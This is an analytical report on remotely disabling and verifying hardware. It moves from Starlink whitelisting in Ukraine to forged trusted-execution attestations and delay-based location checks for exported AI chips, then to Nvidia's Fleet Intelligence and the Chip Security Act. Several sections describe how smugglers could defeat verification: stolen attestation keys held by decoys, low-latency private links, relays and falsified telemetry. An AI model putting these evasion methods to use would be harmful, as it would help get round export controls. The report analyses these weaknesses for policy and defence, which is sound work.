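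The Washington Times (2022) reported that the machines were sitting unused at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. CNN's contact thought the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and said the thieves would make some money even if they only sold the harvesters for spare parts. An electronic lock does not reduce the value of the engine, gearbox or tyres. If parts fetched, say, a fifth of the price of a working machine, the thieves could still have made about $1 million. The reports appeared in early May 2022, before it was clear whether the consultants had succeeded.

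### Registering every Starlink terminal in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects users through small dish-shaped terminals. Ukraine's army depends on it. Russia's army used it too, with terminals bought through intermediaries in other countries. The Insider dates the evidence of this to 2024, and TechSpot mentions thousands of terminals smuggled through Central Asia.

By January 2026 Russia was fitting Starlink terminals to large numbers of drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that the terminals let Russian operators steer drones over longer distances and threaten supply routes well behind the front. The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that SpaceX couldn't simply switch off Starlink across Ukraine, because Ukrainian forces would have lost it too.

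Ukraine and SpaceX first imposed a speed limit. By 31 January the network was blocking any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which excluded most drones but couldn't distinguish Russian drones from Ukrainian ones. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist, under which only approved terminals would connect. The rule covered civilians and businesses as well as the military, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*. Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and everyone else through public service centres or the government's website.

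Microsoft let every Xbox 360 use its online service and banned a console only once it had evidence against it. SpaceX instead used a whitelist, so it didn't have to find the Russian terminals, but every honest user had to register.

SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research centre. The Institute for the Study of War gives 1 February, probably because it counts from the start of the speed limit. Musk wrote on 1 February that the measures against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked.

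### What the cut-off did to Russian forces

Blocking Russian forces' Starlink terminals had a quick effect. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said that Russian command had suffered and attacks had fallen in some areas. Ukraine had an interest in saying so, but Russian behaviour supports the claim. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* includes posts about soldiers asking the public for money to buy other communications equipment, and about a pro-government television host who wanted Russia to attack the factories that make Starlink terminals.

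In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. He added that Russia had its own alternatives and only needed time to expand them. If he is right, the cut-off gave Ukraine an advantage only until Russia could replace the service.

Losing Starlink didn't stop the Russian army. OSW reported on 10 February that Russian troops had taken more of Kostiantynivka and recaptured parts of Kupiansk, though they might have advanced faster with Starlink. Five days is also a very short time to judge the effect on a front line.

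Within a week, Russia was trying to get back onto the network, which required terminals that SpaceX believed were Ukrainian. On 11 February Ukraine's security service, the SBU, sent text messages warning that Russians were recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals for Russian troops, and that doing this was a crime. Taradiuk (2026), in *SBU sends text warning Russians are trying to recruit Ukrainians*, reports that the SBU hadn't answered a request for details, so it's unknown how many people accepted or how long any of those terminals stayed connected.

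This is the same attack as putting a clean console's identity into a banned one, except that here a person supplies the identity and risks prosecution for it. Ukraine could trace a registration to the person who made it, which probably raised the price. The terminal's movements might also reveal the misuse if it went behind Russian lines.

### Legitimate users who lost service

Registration burdened legitimate users. A Ukrainian terminal couldn't connect if its owner hadn't registered in time, just like a Russian one. Early on, officials updated the list of approved terminals only once a day, according to *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*, a report on the first approvals by the Ukrainian technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. Someone whose approval just missed an update would have had to wait about 24 hours to connect, which would be an inconvenience for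 a shop and could be much worse for a unit at the front.

The more serious disruption came eight months later, overnight on 14 October 2026, when a new speed limit of 100 miles an hour (about 160 kilometres an hour) took effect on Ukraine's own military terminals. The limit had nothing to do with registration. NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) reports that it interrupted several operations. The terminals used Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which Musk said the US authorities own and control.

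Relations between the American and Ukrainian presidents were in crisis at the time. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the order came from inside the White House but not from the president. Other unnamed sources told Axios that the administration wasn't involved. Ukrainian media reported on the morning of 15 October that full service had returned. Ukraine's forces had lost part of the service overnight even though their terminals were approved, and they could do nothing about it themselves.

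### Setup, operation and service

The cases differ most in what the vendor controlled.

| Equipment | What the vendor or dealer controlled | What the holder could still do | Known ways round |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | Setup after somebody erases the phone | Sell parts | Reset software, which Apple says it has blocked; the owner's password |
| Farm machines | A command to stop working | Sell parts, try to repair the electronics | None confirmed |
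| Starlink terminals | The satellite service | Use other communications | Registration through Ukrainians, with unknown success |

Remote disabling worked most clearly when the company controlled a service the equipment needed. A Starlink terminal is useless without satellites, so SpaceX didn't have to rely on the terminal to follow an instruction or enforce a lock. An iPhone and a combine harvester contain everything they need to work, so Apple and the dealer had to rely on the equipment to disable itself. A smuggled AI chip is more like the harvester than the terminal, because it can run without an outside service.

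It also mattered whether the decision to disable a device came before or after the theft. An iPhone's owner turns on the lock beforehand, and the phone later needs approval to work, so a thief gains nothing by blocking messages to it. The dealer in Melitopol had to notice the theft and get a command through to machines the enemy already held. Ukraine's whitelist resembled Apple's lock in this respect, because unregistered terminals lost service without anyone having to find them.

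No lock recovered the equipment, and the thieves could still sell its parts. Those sales may make another theft worthwhile for a phone thief. Parts are much less useful to someone who needs the whole machine to work, such as a farmer at harvest time or an army steering a drone.

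## Laboratory tests: forged attestations and location by signal delay

A company that disables a stolen phone or satellite terminal has to know which device it is dealing with. A regulator who receives reports from AI chips also has to know which chip sent each one, and can trust a signed report only as much as the key that signed it. Some researchers have tried to forge attestations from servers in their possession. Others have tried to locate a chip from the delay in its replies.

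### Forged attestations from fully updated servers

Cloud customers often run sensitive work on computers they don't own. Server processors from Intel and AMD can keep this work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area with encrypted memory that even the operator's administrators shouldn't be able to read. The processor signs an attestation that the protected area is genuine, and the customer checks the attestation before sending it any secrets.

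Three attacks published in September and October 2025 broke this protection. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker needed physical access to the server. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50, SecurityWeek reported. WireTap cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes to recover a signing key from an Intel server, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap team used the key to forge an attestation and join a blockchain's test network. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

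The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the newer DDR5 memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand parts, and concluded in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could do the same. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

The weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The team used this to recover the key that all the Intel machines' attestations depend on. On the AMD machine, the team recovered signing keys from a program running in the protected area.

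The Intel machines were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. No repair exists, so a verifier can't require one the way Microsoft did with the Xbox 360. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the attack took about 15 minutes, and Intel's standard test gave its highest rating to a forged attestation containing nonsense about the software.

The most important result for AI chips concerns Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on a GPU from the server's operator. The GPU works with a protected area on the main processor, so the customer has to check both. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. They could then run a programming notebook and a chatbot interface without any protection and still pass the checks.

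This was a version of Parno's cuckoo attack, since the GPU that responded wasn't the one doing the work. The researchers didn't extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, so a regulator who only wants to know that a particular GPU still responds would get a genuine signature. But the regulator couldn't rely on the main processor to confirm what software was running or which GPU was beside it.

### The vendors' replies and later results

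Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, from the fourth-generation Xeon to the Xeon 6, and repeats that Intel doesn't intend its protection to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. Intel indicated to the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. Software measures could make the attack harder, but The Hacker News reported that they would probably be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

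Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to the company's own security paper, which Tee and Happel (2026) cite in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

These limits are reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and an employee would have to bring in the equipment and attach it to a running server unnoticed. A smuggler who owns the building would not have to get past guards or hide the work.

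Vendors can fix some of the flaws that physical attacks exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needed physical access and fell outside what AMD promises to prevent, but AMD still released firmware fixes for it in December 2025.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes an attack that was worse for AMD because it needs only software. It recovers the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD derives a separate key from this secret for each firmware version, so that a machine with old, faulty firmware can't pass for an updated one. Someone with the root secret should be able to derive the key for any version, so the verifier could no longer tell an updated machine from an outdated one. The researchers demonstrated this only on Milan, the first generation with this form of protection.

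### What a verifier can do about a stolen key

The cloud industry has mainly responded by checking whose building a server is in. Google now has a public registry of its protected servers. According to Flashbots, which develops blockchain software, a verifier can take a server's identity from an Intel attestation and look it up in the registry. A key stolen from a server in someone's basement would fail this check.

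Intel has proposed a more general system in which any hosting company could sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. Resetting the machine would give it a new identity, so the old statement would no longer cover it, and attestations forged under the old identity would fail. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the necessary software wasn't yet available.

Neither system helps if someone stole a machine's key before a trusted company installed the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod pointed out that the theft could have happened months or years earlier, for example with a second-hand processor. Elod asked how to replace a stolen key and how long that would take, but got no reply.

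The bigger problem for export controls is that these remedies rely on the hosting company, which may be the one moving the chips. A regulator could still revoke a stolen key, but would first have to learn of the theft.

Google can find leaked phone keys because thousands of phones may use the same one. A chip smuggler would have no reason to share keys so widely. The smuggler could copy each chip's key to a separate decoy in the permitted country. Only the decoys would contact the verifier, so each key would appear in only one place.

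Looking for duplicates works better when both copies have to contact the server. If a verifier received replies from Malaysia and China within a minute of each other, both signed with the same key, at least one would have to be false. The verifier could revoke the key, which would stop the decoy from passing, but the smuggled chip would keep working unless it needed something from the server. An inspection could reveal the decoys, since a single small computer might be answering for thousands of chips. The decoys' shared location wouldn't look suspicious to a remote verifier, because the chips in a real data centre share one too.

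The time needed to extract each key therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a smuggler has 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, and needs one key from the main processor of each of the 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes per key, one set of TEE.fail equipment would need about 312 hours, or 13 days of continuous work, plus the time to install it on each server. A large smuggling operation could feasibly do this.

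The keys inside the GPUs would probably cost much more to extract. In *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Petrie points out that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is difficult to remove. Tee and Happel think that specialised tools, such as focused ion beams or laser-scanning microscopes, might be able to extract it. It is unclear whether anyone could do this 10,000 times without damaging many of the chips.

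### How delay limits distance

A regulator can try to check a chip's location without relying on the company that hosts it. GPS isn't much use for this, because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an owner can fake them. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a landmark, a server in a known place.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

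maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, the chip is at most 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. The higher limit is safer against a cheat, because radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than ordinary fibre.

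The real distance is usually much shorter than either limit, because cables rarely run straight and every piece of network equipment adds some delay. The server therefore measures the delay several times and uses the shortest result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated design note, gives 20 measurements as typical.

One server can only place the chip within a circle. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

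An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but making it seem nearer is much harder. If the owner moves a chip 2,500 km from the server, roughly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong, a round trip over fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it takes almost 17. If the verifier requires a reply within five milliseconds, no network route is fast enough.

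The chip also can't send its answer early if it has to sign a fresh nonce, because it can't produce the signature until the nonce arrives. An ordinary "ping", the short message engineers use to test a connection, doesn't provide this guarantee, because another machine can answer it.

Measuring signal delay can show that a chip is near a server but not that it's far away. Alpay and Alpay (2026) explain in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is outside a forbidden country, because the owner may have added the delay. A verifier therefore has to require fast replies from permitted places and treat slow ones as unexplained. AI Frontiers suggests that deliberate delays would stand out because they would make the area of possible locations suspiciously large, perhaps the whole world. But an honest owner's poor connection could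 produce much the same result.

### Private lines and slow signatures

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can add delay but can't reduce it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that they can reduce it by using private fibre and faster connections. Both claims are partly right. No signal can travel faster than light, but most internet traffic takes much longer than light would, so an owner can reduce the delay by finding a better route.

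How much this matters depends on how the verifier converts delay to distance. The physical limit is safe but often too loose to be useful. The design note recommends testing ordinary connections and choosing a distance that covers about 95% of the results for each delay. If this method places a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 600 km, an owner with a very direct private line could keep it 1,000 km away and still have it reply in time. The note says that such an attack would take a lot of money and specialist knowledge, but a company with thousands of smuggled chips might have both.

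Most GPUs can't communicate with a landmark server by themselves, so the main processor has to relay their replies. The design note says that the processor should pass on only messages that the GPU has signed, and that it must not be able to copy the GPU's key.

Existing GPU attestations are too slow for location by signal delay to work well. If the verifier treated the 1.16-second average from the *EnclaveX* test as travel time, the chip could be up to 116,000 km away, although no two places on earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but every 10 milliseconds of uncertainty in that time adds 1,000 km to the possible distance.

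A verifier could check the GPU's signature first and then time quick replies from the main processor. This would show where the processor was, but not necessarily where the GPU was. To locate the GPU, each timed reply would have to include something that only the GPU could produce, and that it could produce quickly.

Even then, a stolen key would defeat the method, because the verifier would accurately measure the distance to the decoy holding the key, wherever the real chip was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

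### Demonstrations on AI chips

The first public demonstration of location by signal delay on an advanced AI chip used Nvidia's H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) says a small team built it in a few weeks with publicly available software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the landmark servers were ordinary ones rented from Google. The demonstration showed that the method needs no new hardware. Neither account gives the number of servers or the location error. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls the prototype "rudimentary".

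The Foundation for American Innovation cites "a dozen or more" servers and a median accuracy of about 60 miles (roughly 100 km) for the method in general, not for the H100 test. The design note reports similar accuracy from studies of ordinary computers.

Nvidia has also demonstrated its own version privately. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes a company official saying only that its accuracy would match that of other internet-based services.

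Alpay and Alpay published much more detail about their tests on rented Nvidia GPUs. In the first test, a machine in Sofia contacted 48 measuring points around the world and got a usable result from 30. The smallest circle calculated from the signal delays had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

The researchers got much better results when they reversed the direction of the measurements and used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, 169 devices got a reply. One reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place, so the researchers discarded that result. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds,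 so the machine could be at most 79 km away if the signal travelled at its speed in fibre, or about 119 km at the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Test | Measuring points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | Within 3,168 km of the nearest point |
| Rented machine with a B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Rented machine with a V100, an older AI chip | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
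| Ordinary computers in Europe | 80 | Error under 100 km |
| Ordinary computers in the United States | 450 | Similar to Europe |

The B200 result was better than the V100 result mainly because a measuring device was closer to the B200. A regulator could improve accuracy by renting more servers near the places that matter. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

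An error of 100 km is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but some borders require better accuracy. Taiwan is only about 130 km from mainland China at the nearest point. If a landmark server were on Taiwan's coast at that point, a reply in less than about 0.87 milliseconds would rule out the mainland, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip could reply that fast only if it were near the server and had a very direct connection to it. Elsewhere, internet providers sometimes send domestic traffic through another country, so a chip that is where its owner says it is can seem much farther away.

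A more basic limitation of the B200 test is that the measuring devices timed a reply from the rented machine's network connection, not a signed reply from the GPU, so the result shows only that something at that internet address was near the data centre. An operator could have put a small computer there to relay traffic to a GPU in another country.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Alpay and Alpay try to solve this with a physical fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences affect how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory, and a program can measure the pattern of delays without a secret key. The pattern stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use, and they used it to distinguish two GPUs perfectly. But the two were different models, which should be easier to tell apart than two copies of the same chip.

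They argue that the fingerprint closes the gap because a relay computer can't reproduce it, but that seems too strong. Measuring the fingerprint takes far longer than the quickest reply, which took 0.79 milliseconds, so the two must be separate measurements, and different machines could supply them. If the fingerprint is always the same, an operator could also record it once and keep resending it.

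Tee and Happel designed their test to prevent such recordings. The verifier sends a random number that changes how the program runs, so the GPU produces a different fingerprint for each number. The manufacturer would have to record some of these fingerprints before selling the chip, and the verifier would use each number only once.

The researchers tested 24 rented H200s, all the same model. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two random numbers, for 480 runs in total. A single new measurement identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two measurements raised this to 100%, though with so few GPUs the true rate could be as low as 98.5%. If the single-measurement error rate were also 1.2% among 10,000 chips, about 120 honest chips would fail each round. The error rate could be higher with more chips, because more of them would have similar fingerprints.

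Timing is a problem here too. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could make the program run just 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved would let them move the chip up to 2,900 km farther away without changing the total delay. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk and say that further tests should cover changes in temperature, transport and ageing, as well as attempts to imitate a GPU's answers with software.

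### The missing test with a hostile owner

In the published tests on AI chips, nobody moved the chips or tried to deceive the verifier. Alpay and Alpay changed only the claimed location and checked whether the delays were consistent with Sydney or New York. Such a test can catch a cloud company that gives customers the wrong address, but it doesn't measure how well the method would work against someone who had rebuilt the network to defeat it.

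A more demanding test would give a skilled team several AI chips, a laboratory and private network connections, and ask them to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. It would record the cost per chip and how many chips the team destroyed. Alpay and Alpay do not claim to have tested this, and they note that an owner with physical control can also cut the power or refuse to run the verifier's test.

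The Foundation for American Innovation argued in July 2025 that running location checks inside existing confidential-computing systems would be a strong deterrent, especially for large data centres that would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. Three months later, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge part of the evidence from those systems. The argument about large data centres still holds if each GPU's key is expensive to extract, but nobody has published that cost.

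## AI chips that report to a verifier, and what happens when they stop

Nvidia will require location reports from some customers, although nobody has publicly tested such reports against a hostile owner. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States will have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Congress may soon require some form of checking for all exported advanced chips.

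Nvidia was under heavy pressure. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the announcement a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress the next day. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators that week he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

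Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. We can't tell how many were abroad, because customers joined voluntarily and at least one early user, Lambda, is an American company. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

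Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software that data-centre customers could install to find overheating, wasted power and failing parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that a voluntary tool might do little to stop smugglers. Nvidia released the software free to all data-centre customers in 2026.

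The service works like this:

1. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and connects it to the customer's account with a code from Nvidia.
2. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of readings. According to Nvidia (2026), these include power use, temperature, memory, errors and software versions.
3. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU. Another Nvidia service compares them with approved values and returns a pass or a fail.
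4. The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes location only as a label that the customer sets. A new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. A customer who secretly moved a server abroad could leave the label unchanged.

Nvidia seems to have a better method as well. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server readings and signal delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

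Nvidia's service supports three generations of GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation, the signed check, only for the newer two. For Hopper chips such as the H100, it apparently relies on unsigned readings. The agent that sends these readings is open source, so customers can see exactly what it collects, but a dishonest customer could change it to send invented temperatures for a chip that had been moved elsewhere. The chip would still appear to be reporting. Blackwell chips have to sign a response every day, so to hide a missing one, the owner would need to relay the request to it or copy its key.

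A chip's correct location also doesn't show who is using it, because people can use it remotely over the internet. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese developers doing this with American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (full statement in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

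The customer sees the most data. Nvidia runs the cloud service that stores it for 365 days, unless the customer chooses another period, and also collects anonymous information about faults. The US government doesn't seem to have direct access. Nvidia describes the service as a way for customers to verify their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the customer presumably presents the records. The inventory comes as a CSV file, which anyone can edit, so a careful auditor would ask for Nvidia's own copy and want a fixed retention period.

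### If the reports stop

When a server stops reporting, its chips keep working. The agent can read the server's settings but can't change them, so it can't stop a GPU. The user guide mentions no consequence for a server that stops reporting, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced one.

The operator of an AI data centre can therefore do without the service, as the owner of a banned Xbox 360 did without Xbox Live. Training a model takes chips, electricity, data and software, and a company can have all of these in one building. A company that rents out computing power needs an internet connection to its customers but not to Nvidia, so it can block only the reports and keep operating.

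If the same data centre's chips instead needed a new licence every two weeks, blocking contact with the verifier would normally stop them when their last licence ran out.

| | Report-only scheme | Licence that the chip must renew |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Fleet Intelligence | Petrie's designs |
| Chip loses contact | Keeps working | Works until the licence runs out |
| Who has to act on silence | An inspector, the vendor or a regulator | Nobody |
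| How an owner might beat it | Stay silent, or send false reports | Disable the halt, or get approvals under false pretences |
| Long failure of the vendor's server | Gaps in the records | Honest customers' chips stop |
| State of development | In use | No current AI chip has it |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check, though not necessarily an electronic one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip.

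Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, lists several methods the department could choose from, including inspections, company statements and location signals. The toughest option would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. Even under this option, a GPU that never came online could keep working without reporting its location.

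The bill also bars reading it as a requirement for kill switches or geofencing (a lock that stops a chip from working outside an approved area). The department would therefore struggle to use this law to require chips that stop when they lose contact. A manufacturer could still add such a feature voluntarily.

Rehman, who has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. A company that knows the date can hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. If its chips were missing, it would have to bring them back or borrow others, which is harder but might be possible for a small number. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline far too long. If the bill became law in December 2026, companies might be able to export chips without the required mechanism until December 2027.

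The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, and other members had called for the committee to take up legislation to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, backed a group of such bills for the first time on 3 December. It doesn't name the bills, so his support for this one is likely but not certain.

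### Approving a chip that has no connection

A chip can need regular approval without needing an internet connection. If we combine parts of Petrie's two designs, offline licensing would work roughly like this:

1. The chip creates a random number and writes it to a small file, signed with its device key.
2. An employee carries the file to a computer with an internet connection and sends it to the organisation that issues licences.
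3. The issuer checks the signature and looks up the chip. It might check who should own the chip, whether anyone has reported it stolen, and whether the last inspection found it in the right place.
4. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs an approval that contains the chip's random number and an allowance of time or computation.
5. The employee carries the approval back to the chip, which checks the signature and the number.
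6. The chip uses up its allowance as it works, and stops or slows down when nothing is left.

If each chip's approval were one kilobyte, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 10 megabytes for each round, which would fit on any memory stick.

A time allowance requires a clock that the owner can't stop or set back, and a disconnected chip has no outside clock to check its own against. Computation is easier to limit because the chip only has to count the work it does, but an allowance for 14 days of constant work would last 28 days on a chip that was busy half the time.

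Power cuts are another problem, because a chip in Petrie's 2025 design starts with no allowance every time it powers up. With a live connection it could get a new approval quickly, but with hand delivery a brief power cut could leave 10,000 chips idle until someone brought new approvals. The chip could instead store its remaining allowance, but it would need memory that the owner couldn't reset. Otherwise the owner could restore the old value and use the same approval repeatedly.

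Hand delivery also prevents the issuer from using signal delay to find the chip, because someone may have carried the file around for an hour, or a smuggler may have emailed it from another country. The issuer therefore needs some other reason to refuse.

Offline licensing therefore needs inspections too, but it lets the issuer act on their findings even after the chips have gone. If an inspector finds 400 chips missing under a report-only scheme, whoever has them can keep using them. With licensing, the issuer can refuse any more approvals, and the chips will stop when their allowances run out.

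A smuggler might persuade a licensed company to keep requesting approvals for chips it had already handed over, much as Russians tried to recruit Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals. But the company would have to repeat the lie for every renewal, and an inspection at any point could expose it. Under a report-only scheme, the company could claim the chips had broken.

### How many silent chips are missing?

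Servers stop reporting for many innocent reasons, such as a failed network connection, the removal of a broken part, or a software reinstall that leaves out the reporting agent. If a regulator treated every silent server as smuggled, most of its investigations would lead to causes like these.

The rates in this example are invented, but they show how much timing matters. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and ordinary faults cause 25 servers to stop reporting each day, or 750 in a 30-day month. Half of these report again within a day, 90% within a week and 98% within 30 days. Smugglers also remove some servers during the same month, and none of those reports again.

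| Inspect servers that have been silent for | Ordinary faults on the list | Share smuggled if smugglers took 50 servers | Share smuggled if they took 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a day | 375 | 12% | 1% |
| More than a week | 75 | 40% | 6% |
| More than 30 days | 15 | 77% | 25% |

For example, after 30 days the list would contain 50 smuggled servers and 15 with ordinary faults, so about 77% of the servers on it would be smuggled. Waiting saves the inspectors many wasted trips, but it also gives the smugglers time to use the servers. The 50 servers contain 400 GPUs, which could do up to 12,000 chip-days of work in those 30 days.

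Grouping the silent servers by owner would help. At the same fault rates, a company with 200 servers should have a server go silent for more than 30 days only about once every four months. If 50 of its servers went silent, something unusual would clearly have happened, although it might be a fire or a bankruptcy.

Large companies could hide small thefts more easily. A company with 5,000 servers would expect about six long silences a month, and chance alone would often make the number two or three higher or lower. Two stolen servers a month wouldn't stand out, but they would add up to 192 GPUs in a year. The company would then have about 96 long silences that year instead of 72. The regulator might notice the difference, but only if it had a good estimate of the company's normal fault rate.

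When a company says a chip stopped reporting because it broke, inspectors can often settle the question by asking to see the server. A dead chip can't sign anything, so the inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and repair records. Nvidia could help by requiring customers to return failed chips before it replaced them, though this wouldn't affect a company that didn't want replacements.

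Inspectors also don't have to wait for servers to stop reporting. If 50 of the 1,000 servers at a site are missing, a surprise check of 50 chosen at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one missing. Such checks can also catch owners who send false reports to make missing servers appear present. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers after delivery. Remote reports could help it choose which sites to visit, but if it visited only those where servers had stopped reporting, it would miss smugglers who fake reports.

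### Making silence expensive

A customer who wants more chips has a good reason to keep reporting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

The US government can also refuse more sales than it used to. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes rules from November 2026 that require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Officials could reject an application from a buyer whose earlier chips had stopped reporting.

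Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. For companies like this, reporting could become a condition of buying chips.

Suppose a cloud company could make $20 million by secretly passing on some of its chips, and expects $100 million in profit from chips it hopes to buy in future. The threat of losing those chips should deter it if the chance of being caught is above 20%. A front company that smugglers set up for one purchase has no future profit to lose, so the threat of refusing it further sales wouldn't deter it. The government would have to prosecute the people behind the front company, assuming it could identify and reach them.

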